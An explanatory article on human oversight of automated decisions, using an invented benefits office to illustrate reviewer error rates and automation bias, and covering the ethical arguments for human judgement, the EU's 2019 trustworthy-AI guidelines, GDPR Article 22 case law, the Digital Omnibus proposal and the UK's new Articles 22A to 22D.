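# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions and the Risk That It Erodes

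## What human oversight of automated decisions is and how it decreases

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor a computer system that makes or recommends decisions, judge its outputs, and change or stop those that are wrong. Public agencies, banks, employers and hospitals use such systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a treatment, and many of these organisations keep a person in the process as a safeguard. Oversight decreases when people lose real influence over the decisions. An organisation may remove the reviewer, or keep a reviewer who lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change a result.

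The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 AI risks from 74 frameworks, covers this danger under "overreliance on AI systems" and "loss of human agency". The latter includes people handing key decisions over to AI.

### Automated decisions and decision support

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision, or to produce the output that in effect settles it. The system need not contain any AI. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also applies the term to systems that follow fixed, programmed rules. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), limits the term to solely automated decisions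 with significant effects on a person. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The wide sense is more useful for thinking about oversight, because an office has to find out whether its reviewers have real influence, and calling a decision automated in the narrow sense assumes that they have none.

In decision support, a system recommends or scores and a person formally decides. The EDPS treats such systems as partially automated and warns organisations not to assume that a human signature at the end makes the whole process human. The system has already selected which data matter and drawn inferences from them before the person sees anything. If the person then accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which the researcher Ben Wagner calls "quasi-automation".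 Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to organise oversight accordingly. In EU law, a deployer is the body that uses a system, and a provider is the body that develops it or places it on the market.

The EDPS also defines two adjectives that are common in this literature. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on results, so an organisation can't show that its oversight meets either one just by showing that a person is assigned to it.

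### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day. An automated system reads each one and recommends granting or refusing it, and 5% of its recommendations, or 50 a day, are wrong. Ten reviewers work seven hours each, so they have 4,200 minutes in total, or 4.2 minutes per application, if they take no breaks and do nothing else. In that time a reviewer can open the file and compare the income on the form with the payslip, but probably can't call the applicant.

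An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. Overrides can be good or bad, so two numbers are necessary to describe a group of reviewers. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that they overturn. The false-alarm rate is the share of its right outputs that they wrongly overturn. Suppose the ten reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Their day then looks like this:

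| | System wrong (50 cases) | System right (950 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 30 errors corrected | 19 errors introduced |
| Reviewer accepts | 20 errors missed | 931 correct decisions |

The office ends the day with 39 wrong decisions, where the system alone would have made 50. Ten people's work has removed 11 errors. If the false-alarm rate were 4%, the reviewers would spoil 38 good recommendations, the total would rise to 58, and the applicants as a group would be better off without the review. Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, review reduces the number of errors only if the hit rate is more than nineteen times the false-alarm rate. (This counts all errors alike. An office might reasonably think that wrongly refusing someone's rent money is worse than wrongly paying it, and accept more false alarms of one kind to avoid misses of the other.)

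The plain override rate, which managers can most easily see, is much less informative. The reviewers in the table override 4.9% of cases. Reviewers who reversed 50 files at random would override 5%, catch two or three errors, and leave the office with about 95 wrong decisions. Agreement rates have the same defect. The EDPS mentions an audit that found police officers had followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Flawless reviewers in the benefits office would also agree with their system in 95% of cases.

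Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect the evidence against it. Suppose a system recommends refusal because an applicant's recorded income is too high, but a letter in the file shows that the job ended last month. A reviewer who would have found the letter without the recommendation sees "refuse" at the top of the screen, skims the file and agrees. Experimenters have found this bias even in experienced radiologists. It lowers the hit rate, but a low hit rate does not prove bias. The letter may never have reached the file, or the reviewer may have seen it and been afraid to overrule the system.

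### In the loop, on the loop and in command

People who write about oversight usually describe the reviewer's position in relation to a loop. Many later writers start from the definitions in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission thought was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

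These labels are no longer used consistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Under the Commission's definitions, that researcher looks much more like a human in the loop. Two organisations can therefore use the same label in their promises to a regulator and build quite different arrangements.

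Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to fix this by asking what the person causes. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without their contribution, a role the paper compares to a gate. A human is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, which the paper compares to a switch. The benefits office can apply the test by asking what would happen if all ten reviewers called in sick. They are in the loop if applications would pile up until they returned, and on the loop if the payments and refusals would still go out at six o'clock. By this test, a compulsory sign-off puts a reviewer in the loop even if they do it mechanically.

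People can intervene in an automated system at different times. They may watch it live and step in before a decision takes effect. They may read the logs every week, which can change how the system treats next week's applicants but comes too late to stop last week's refusals. Or they may set limits in advance, for instance by forbidding the system to refuse anyone with dependent children, and revise the limits as results come in. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Their scheme considers whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass. An office that holds the day's decisions overnight and checks them before release can still stop each one.

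Baum and Laux also make a stricter claim, that only the switch counts as oversight proper. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. Having to click "approve" on every case does not make someone an overseer. A well-run switch may therefore protect applicants better than a perfunctory gate. This matters for reading EU law because the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which are AI systems in uses that the Act lists as seriously affecting safety or rights, such as hiring or credit. Common usage is looser, and the EDPS definition can include a reviewer who both acts on every case and judges it. Baum and Laux allow that one person can hold both roles, but they see a conflict because someone whose action keeps the process moving is badly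 placed to stand back and criticise it. Where a single reviewer must do both, they suggest that someone independent should examine the overall pattern of decisions.

A person's position in the loop also doesn't show whether their judgement is independent of the machine. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case, with an intensive-care clinician who has used a warning system for so long that they have adopted its picture of a patient in danger. The clinician can still override an alarm, but the judgement they use to do so comes partly from the system they are supposed to check.

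Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before the current wave of AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their work gave rise to the levels of automation, a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the scale by applying it separately to different stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux point out that between these two levels, the person's silence changes from refusing the action to allowing it.

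### Four ways oversight decreases

The most obvious way to reduce oversight is to remove the person. The benefits office could deliberately let the system grant simple applications by itself and send only the refusals to reviewers. An organisation can also remove the person without noticing. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted by the legal publisher Chambers). The employers often did not realise this. For example, an employer whose software rejects half the applications before a recruiter sees them may believe that a recruiter makes every decision.

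Oversight can also decrease when an organisation keeps all its reviewers but gives each of them more cases. Suppose the benefits office takes over its neighbours' work and now receives 10,000 applications a day, with the same staff and the same 5% error rate. The reviewers' 4,200 minutes now allow about 25 seconds per case. They must still approve every decision, and no rule has changed, but the office would need a hundred reviewers to restore the old 4.2 minutes per case. How much the shorter time weakens review depends on the task. The EDPS compares checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the photograph shows an offence. Most benefit claims need the slower kind of judgement. If the reviewers caught 30% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, they would miss 350 a day, up from 20.

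Reviewers may rubber-stamp outputs, approving them without examining them, even when they have plenty of time. A reviewer may lack the expertise to question a score, or may expect trouble from managers for a mistaken override but none for agreeing with the system. Some offices also set targets for the number of files closed. From outside, the process looks the same as before, with a name and a time stamp on every decision. The hit rate would show the difference, but the office can measure it only by independently checking a set of cases to find out which recommendations were wrong.

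Finally, an organisation can review decisions after they take effect. With 10,000 applications a day, the benefits office might let the system decide and have its ten reviewers examine a random tenth of the cases the following week, at the old 4.2 minutes each. They would see about 50 of each day's 500 errors. Nobody would review the other 450, and even the wrongly refused applicants in the sample would already have gone without the money. The EDPS raises both objections to sampling. Unlike 25-second reviews, however, these reviews would allow the office to read enough files carefully to notice, say, that most of the wrong refusals concern self-employed people. It could then correct the system for everyone who applies later. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which would recover some of the lost protection.

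One kind of decrease in oversight can easily lead to another. Reviewers with 25 seconds per decision start to rubber-stamp, a manager notices that they hardly ever change anything, and the office concludes that it can do without them. Meanwhile, the reviewers may be deskilled, meaning they lose the ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a similar process, in which each round of delegation slightly weakens the next round of oversight. Less oversight is not always a mistake. The European Commission accepted in 2019 that people would oversee some systems less than others, and asked for more extensive testing and stricter governance of those systems.

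There are four main views of what to do. Some people think ethics and law should require a human in decisions that seriously affect someone. Others think the human check is a false safeguard that makes bad systems look acceptable, and many of them would prefer institutional oversight, in which agencies, regulators or the public control whether and how an organisation uses a system. A third group would let machines decide alone wherever they are more accurate than people. A fourth thinks human oversight can work if organisations design it carefully and test it. The disagreement is largely about three questions of fact. The first is whether people catch the machine's errors, and the second is whether oversight that works at the start still works after years of routine in an organisation. The third is whether people can oversee AI agents, systems that carry out a task through many actions of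 their own, such as sending messages or changing records, when they take far more actions than anyone could read.

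## The ethical case for human oversight and the EU guidelines of 2019

People who want a human involved in decisions about benefits, jobs or bail usually argue first that machines make mistakes. This argument weakens as machines improve. A more ambitious claim is that some decisions about people should stay under human judgement even when the machine is accurate.

To test the reasons behind this claim, suppose that the invented benefits office buys a system whose 1,000 daily recommendations all match what the benefit rules require on the true facts. If the ten reviewers still have a false-alarm rate of 2%, they will turn 20 correct decisions a day into wrong ones and correct nothing. Any reason for keeping them has to be strong enough to justify those 20 errors.

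Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, reviews the arguments of legal scholars who think only the results matter when AI judges cases. Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. On this view, the system need not take the legal rules into account as long as its decisions conform to them. Richard Susskind calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it.

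Tasioulas has doubts about this, and opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two doctors. One treats slaves, prescribes without explaining anything and hurries off to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, asks about the illness, explains it and waits for consent. The second doctor's manner seems valuable in itself, but he also learns from talking to his patients and so presumably cures more of them. Arguments for human judgement often mix the value of treating people well with the value of good results in the same way.

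### Dignity and autonomy

The dignity argument is that anyone whose freedom or livelihood is at stake deserves another person's attention, which a machine can't give. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted on the website CCR Voices, thinks a right to a human decision would fit well among universal human rights because its justifications resemble those for due process, political participation, equality and dignity. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

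This argument holds even if the machine makes no errors, since it concerns how an office treats people and not what it decides. It is less convincing in simple cases. A clerk who looks up a payment in a printed table gives the applicant no more attention than a computer would, and few people find that degrading. Many applicants would also rather have a correct payment today than wait until next month for a considerate one. The argument is strongest where the decision is a judgement of a person, such as whether they are guilty of a crime or fit to raise a child. It counts against rubber-stamping as much as against full automation, because a reviewer with 25 seconds per file doesn't give the person concerned any real attention either.

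Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a more exact version of the argument. They argue that in a democracy, whoever judges others should be open to judgement in turn. A juror who convicts a thief could one day be put on trial, but a machine could not. They would therefore accept robot judges and jurors only once there are robot defendants. In a passage that the review journal Jotwell quotes, they call arguments from machine error "certainly valid today", but their own argument does not depend on such errors. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, describe role-reversibility as a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense".

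Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the point is to restrain cruelty, a machine with no cruel impulses may not need the restraint. This is a good reply if role-reversal is only a means. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also tie it to self-rule, and using a well-behaved machine doesn't mean that citizens govern themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. Their argument is much weaker when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank isn't governing on the public's behalf, whether its staff or its software makes the decision.

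Autonomy is a weaker ground for compulsory review than it first appears, because when a reviewer takes over a decision from a machine, control passes to another official rather than to the applicant. An option to ask for a human decision would give the applicant somewhat more control, but it is hard to say how far it should go. Michele Loi, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers raise this problem for scoring systems in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, their response to a draft of the EU guidelines. If people may opt out of a score that AI produces, why not out of an older statistical table that does the same job? And if someone opts out of a credit score, who bears the cost when the lender can't assess them?

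Autonomy may matter more for the public as a whole. The philosopher John Danaher holds that legitimate procedures must let people take part in and understand them, as Koulu (2020) reports in *Human Control over Automation*. Citizens who can't follow how their agencies decide lose some autonomy even if every decision is right. Having a person review every file does little to restore it. Publishing the rules and letting elected bodies decide whether to use the system would probably do more.

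In the abstract of a talk listed on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, the speaker says that justifying a right to a human decision is "surprisingly involved – though not impossible". The speaker adds that broader principles of justice may often serve its purposes better than an individual right.

### Judging the individual case

Suppose the benefit rules refuse anyone with savings above a fixed limit. One applicant is over the limit only because her late mother's insurer paid out last week, and the funeral bill arrives tomorrow. A system that applies the rules without error will refuse her. A reviewer who reads the file may see that the limit is meant to exclude people who have money to live on, and that she needs hers for the funeral.

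Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He distinguishes this from consistency and non-discrimination, which a machine might serve quite well. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, raises a related objection that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns across a population, whereas the law has traditionally relied on a careful evaluation of the individual.

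Whether this reason still holds for a machine that makes no errors depends on what counts as an error. If a decision is right whenever it follows the rules, the reason still holds, because the applicant objects to the rule being applied to her at all. But if the right decision is the best one all things considered, a perfect machine would have noticed the funeral bill and made the exception. The argument then depends on a further premise, that no machine could ever judge a case on its own merits. This premise is harder to defend, because a system that reads the whole file can respond to an unusual fact, and experienced reviewers constantly generalise from earlier applicants.

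Henderson and Brennan-Marquez do defend a premise of this kind for mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. But not everyone thinks officials should be merciful. Tasioulas, who has defended equity and mercy, notes that Kant disagreed. Kant described equity as "a mute divinity that must not be heard" and considered mercy towards offenders, with narrow exceptions, the highest injustice. In many benefit decisions the law also leaves no discretion, so the reviewer who finds the funeral bill has to refuse as well.

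Binns also sees a difficulty in his own position, which is that people may apply human judgement unevenly and so create a new inequity. If the benefits office sends only some files to reviewers, only those applicants have a chance of an exception. Much also depends on which reviewer they get. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose work Tasioulas summarises, call this sort of unwanted variation "noise". Some judges are harsher than others, and the same judge may be harsher after a weekend when his football team lost. An office can limit the problem by recording its exceptions and turning the common ones into rules. It cannot remove the problem entirely, because those rules will again treat people as members of a group.

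### Contesting a decision

The right to contest a decision is of little use unless someone who can change the result reviews the challenge. Applicants also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to dispute it. Koulu cites the legal theorists Mireille Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries, who think this right becomes more important as computers take over more decisions.

The argument from contestability depends more on the possibility of error than the argument from dignity does. If the office's system were perfect, every appeal on the facts would fail. But the office could not know the system was perfect without checking cases, and applicants know things about their own lives that no file contains. The argument therefore keeps its force in any real office, though it loses most of it in the thought experiment. Even with a perfect system, an applicant might want to argue that the savings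 limit itself is unlawful, and would need a court or another body with the power to set it aside.

This reason requires a person to examine a decision when someone objects, but it does not require a human in the loop. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 applicants object each day. If the office reviewed only their files, its ten reviewers would have 140 minutes for each objection instead of 4.2 minutes for each application, enough to phone the applicant and track down a missing letter. But people who don't object would get no human attention. Some will be too ill to write, won't understand the refusal, or will assume that the computer must be right. Those who do object may wait weeks for money they need now.

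A second machine could perhaps review applicants' objections. If it examined them well and had the power to change results, the argument from contestability would give little reason to reject it. An applicant who finds this unsatisfactory probably also wants a person to be accountable for the decision.

### Someone who answers for the decision

Someone who answers for a decision gives reasons to the people it affects, stands by them, and accepts the consequences if the reasons turn out to be bad. In an earlier version of his paper, Tasioulas (2023) names answerability, along with explainability and reciprocity, as a value that writers overlook when they judge AI only by its output. He argues that these three values bring out what might be lost if AI replaced a judge, though they don't by themselves show that AI could never properly do so in any context.

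This reason survives the perfect machine. The woman with the funeral bill can reasonably ask somebody why she must go without, even if the refusal was correct under the rules. A computer can produce an explanation, but it can't resign or apologise in any way that would matter to her. The explanation may also have little to do with the decision. Tasioulas points out that the internal parts of a deep-learning system don't correspond to the rules and principles that a competent lawyer would weigh. Volokh's AI judge might therefore write a persuasive opinion that is no record of how it reached the result. (Human judges sometimes do this too, but a colleague or a higher court can question them about it.)

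It is less obvious that the reviewer should be the one to answer for the decision. The minister who set the savings limit and the director who bought the system made the choices that matter most to the person affected. Koulu mentions a more practical reason for keeping people involved, that liability law requires a human who can be held responsible. An office can meet that requirement on paper by putting a reviewer's name on every file, but then blame may fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. The need for someone to answer for decisions is therefore at least as strong a reason for institutional oversight as for a human in the loop.

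### The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

The best-known official statement of the ethical case is the set of guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence presented on 8 April 2019. The European Commission had brought together the group's 52 members in June 2018. The Commission's page on the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The first is "human agency and oversight", which means that AI systems should help people make informed decisions and support their fundamental rights, and that organisations should ensure proper oversight by keeping a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

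*Human Agency and Oversight*, an online reference page that restates this part of the guidelines, describes the purpose of oversight as helping to ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other harm. According to the passage on agency, the user's autonomy is central, and key to this is the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

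Like the Commission, the guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance when there is less human oversight. Under this rule, the benefits office could let its system grant simple claims on its own, provided that the office first tested the system thoroughly on past claims and tightly controlled changes to it.

The rule makes good sense as a response to error. It addresses dignity and answerability less well, because testing does not give the woman with the funeral bill someone to talk to. The guidelines set a limit elsewhere by treating some rights and principles, including human dignity, as absolute. They state that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system should not go ahead in that form. An office would still have to work out which of its decisions fall beyond that limit.

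To make the requirements practical, the group added a list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems. Organisations tested the list from June to December 2019, and the group presented a final version in July 2020. Because organisations assess themselves, one that overrates its reviewers will probably overrate them on the list too.

### The dispute over ethics-washing

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is mainly an insider's account of how 52 people with different interests agreed on a text in nine months, after more than 500 comments on a draft. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission but wrote the article in her own name. She lists human oversight within the first requirement but does not argue for it or discuss it at length. The most heated argument in the group lasted until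 the final hour of the last meeting. It concerned the risks of artificial general intelligence (machines able to learn any intellectual task a human can) and of machines that make moral judgements of their own.

Her main thesis is that governing AI requires both ethics and law. Laws can lag behind technology or depart from ethical norms, and ethical guidelines are not binding.

Several commenters on the draft suspected "ethics-washing", which means adopting ethical principles to avoid binding regulation. Smuha cites Ben Wagner, who described quasi-automation, as a source for the idea. The group's membership added to the suspicion. According to Loi's response, the group had 24 business representatives, 17 academics, five people from civil society and six others. Loi also reports criticism that business interests dominated the group and that it had too little time to deliberate.

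Smuha replies that the group revised the text to separate legal duties from ethical ones, and that the final version disclaims any intention to replace or deter regulation. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make law, so she considers complaints that the guidelines are not binding misdirected. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had announced a pause on new ones. As for business influence, the group adopted the text by consensus, and every member could write a dissent but none did. She adds that on the most controversial points, members often did not split according to the interests they represented.

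Her best evidence is the group's second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019. There the same experts called on the EU to consider binding duties for AI systems with a potentially significant impact on human lives, including traceability, auditability and oversight before deployment. People who want to escape regulation don't usually ask for that. (Oversight before deployment is also a different safeguard from a reviewer who judges single cases, and closer to institutional oversight.)

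The reply defends the group better than it defends the Commission, which chose to ask for voluntary guidelines first. Unanimous signatures are also weak evidence against business influence, since the group may have dropped the most demanding parts to get everyone to sign. Later events mostly support Smuha. The EU AI Act made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty, and its preamble cites the seven principles of 2019. The guidelines did not prevent binding rules, though nobody can say whether they delayed them.

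Koulu worried in 2020 that human oversight would pass from EU policy into law without enough scrutiny, since even non-binding documents from a powerful institution can shape later laws. Her objection is almost the opposite of the charge of ethics-washing. She argues that the policy documents ignored earlier research on how poorly people control automated systems. She also warns that once oversight defines people's legal rights and duties, it becomes harder to question whether oversight works at all.

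## Laws that require a human in automated decisions

When Koulu wrote, EU data protection law had restricted automated decisions for decades, and the AI Act has since added duties about oversight itself. The two laws use different techniques. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation must either involve a person or meet extra conditions. The AI Act lets organisations use high-risk systems but requires that capable people oversee them. Under the GDPR, the hard question is how much a person must do before the machine no longer counts as deciding alone. Under the AI Act, it is how good the overseers must be. Neither law answers with a number. (Governments have adopted many policies of these kinds, 41 of which the researcher Ben Green has surveyed.)

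### Article 22 of the GDPR

Legal restrictions on automated decisions are much older than today's AI. A French law of 1978 stopped courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people in every member state some protection against decisions made by machines alone, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the directive's rule in May 2018.

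Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes processing by any computer system, so the invented benefits office can't avoid the article by using fixed, programmed rules instead of AI. In joint guidelines of February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities list granting or refusing a social benefit, such as housing benefit, as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

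Data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the word "right" in its text suggests that an applicant has to object first. The EU's Court of Justice agreed with the authorities in 2023. This reading helps people who don't know that a machine decided their case.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if:

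- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

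The benefits office has no contract with its applicants, and it can't rely much on their consent. Someone who needs rent money can hardly refuse, and according to the preamble to the GDPR, people are unlikely to consent freely when they deal with a public authority. The office therefore needs a law that permits automated decisions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion or margin of judgement. Under such a rule, the office could automatically refuse the woman with the funeral bill only if the law let officials make no exceptions to the savings limit.

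The minimum safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR apply to automated decisions based on a contract or consent. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide its own safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions human intervention among them, but national parliaments have some freedom in what they write. An applicant who is automatically refused a benefit therefore has to check national law for the right to ask for human intervention, which the GDPR itself gives to someone automatically refused a loan.

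If a reviewer does enough for a decision to count as partly human, all of Article 22 also stops applying, including the right to contest the decision, though the applicant may still have an appeal under other laws. An organisation that dislikes the article's conditions therefore has a reason to add only the minimum human involvement that will count.

### How much involvement counts

Under the authorities' guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated, even if they sign it.

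In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted that they were, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. The burden of proof matters a great deal in such cases because only the company knows what its staff looked at and for how long. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so one that can produce only reviewers' names and time stamps is in a weak position.

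The test is sensible but leaves much open to argument. It sets no minimum review time, and could hardly set one for every kind of decision. A reviewer with 4.2 minutes may well consider all the relevant data if the claim depends on one payslip, but can't if it concerns a disability and the file contains sixty pages of medical letters. The guidelines also don't require reviewers to catch any particular share of the machine's errors, so a conscientious reviewer who reads everything and still misses most of them seems to comply.

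### When a score is the decision

The *SCHUFA* ruling (case C-634/21) dealt with a different way around Article 22, in which one organisation calculates a score and another formally decides. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

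On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

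The ruling brings the law closer to the EDPS's advice to presume that a system is deciding if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It also gives lawyers a difficult question of fact. Suppose the benefits office buys its recommendations from an outside company, and reviewers agree with 95% of them. The reviewers may be drawing strongly on the system, but flawless reviewers would agree just as often if 95% of the recommendations were correct. A better test would be whether a different recommendation would have changed the result. If someone secretly reversed the recommendations in a set of files and reviewers still agreed with most of them, the company would be deciding these claims, even though the reviewers signed them.

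The ruling's reach is less clear when one department scores applications and another in the same office signs the decisions. The Court's concern about a gap in protection is weaker here because no outside firm is hiding the method. The test against token gestures could still lead to the same result.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling makes the right to contest more useful, but only for decisions that count as automated.

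### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. A companion proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dealt with the AI Act and has become law, but the main package has not.

The Commission wanted to make two changes to Article 22. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also wanted to widen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

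The second change matters more in practice. Suppose a bank's system answers loan applications at eleven at night, and a clerk could answer them the next morning. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, so the clerk's availability weakens the bank's case for automation. Under the Commission's proposal, it would no longer count against the bank. The applicant could still ask for human intervention after a refusal. The change would not help the benefits office, which has no contract to rely on.

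Member states resisted the new structure in the Council of the EU, which represents their governments. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the structure. The relief was only partly justified. An explanatory note of 17 April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions, but clarifies the contract exception in a recital, a passage in the law's preamble. An organisation assessing whether an automated decision is necessary would not have to show that only a machine could make it. The Council's revised text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains the same clarification. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so the bank would have a good argument but not the rule that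 the Commission had proposed.

The Council was due to settle its position in June, but a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to the *Digital Omnibus* page of the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The agreed text probably keeps the spring compromise on Article 22, since White's summary of its main changes to the GDPR, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions.

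Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has a position too. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl expects its position in February 2027. In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU leaders had wanted all pending packages of this kind agreed by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but they will miss that target. For now, the 2018 wording of Article 22 still applies.

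### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. These reverse the old default, so organisations may now make most types of significant decision by machine alone if they provide safeguards. A narrower group of decisions remains restricted.

Article 22A defines a decision as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It also says that anyone assessing whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

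Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. The article also forbids solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground covering purposes such as preventing crime. Our benefits office could therefore automate a housing claim based on income and rent fairly easily, but would have to meet the stricter conditions for a disability claim.

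Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike the EU's minimum safeguards, these also cover decisions that a law authorises, so benefit applicants don't depend on each authorising law to provide them.

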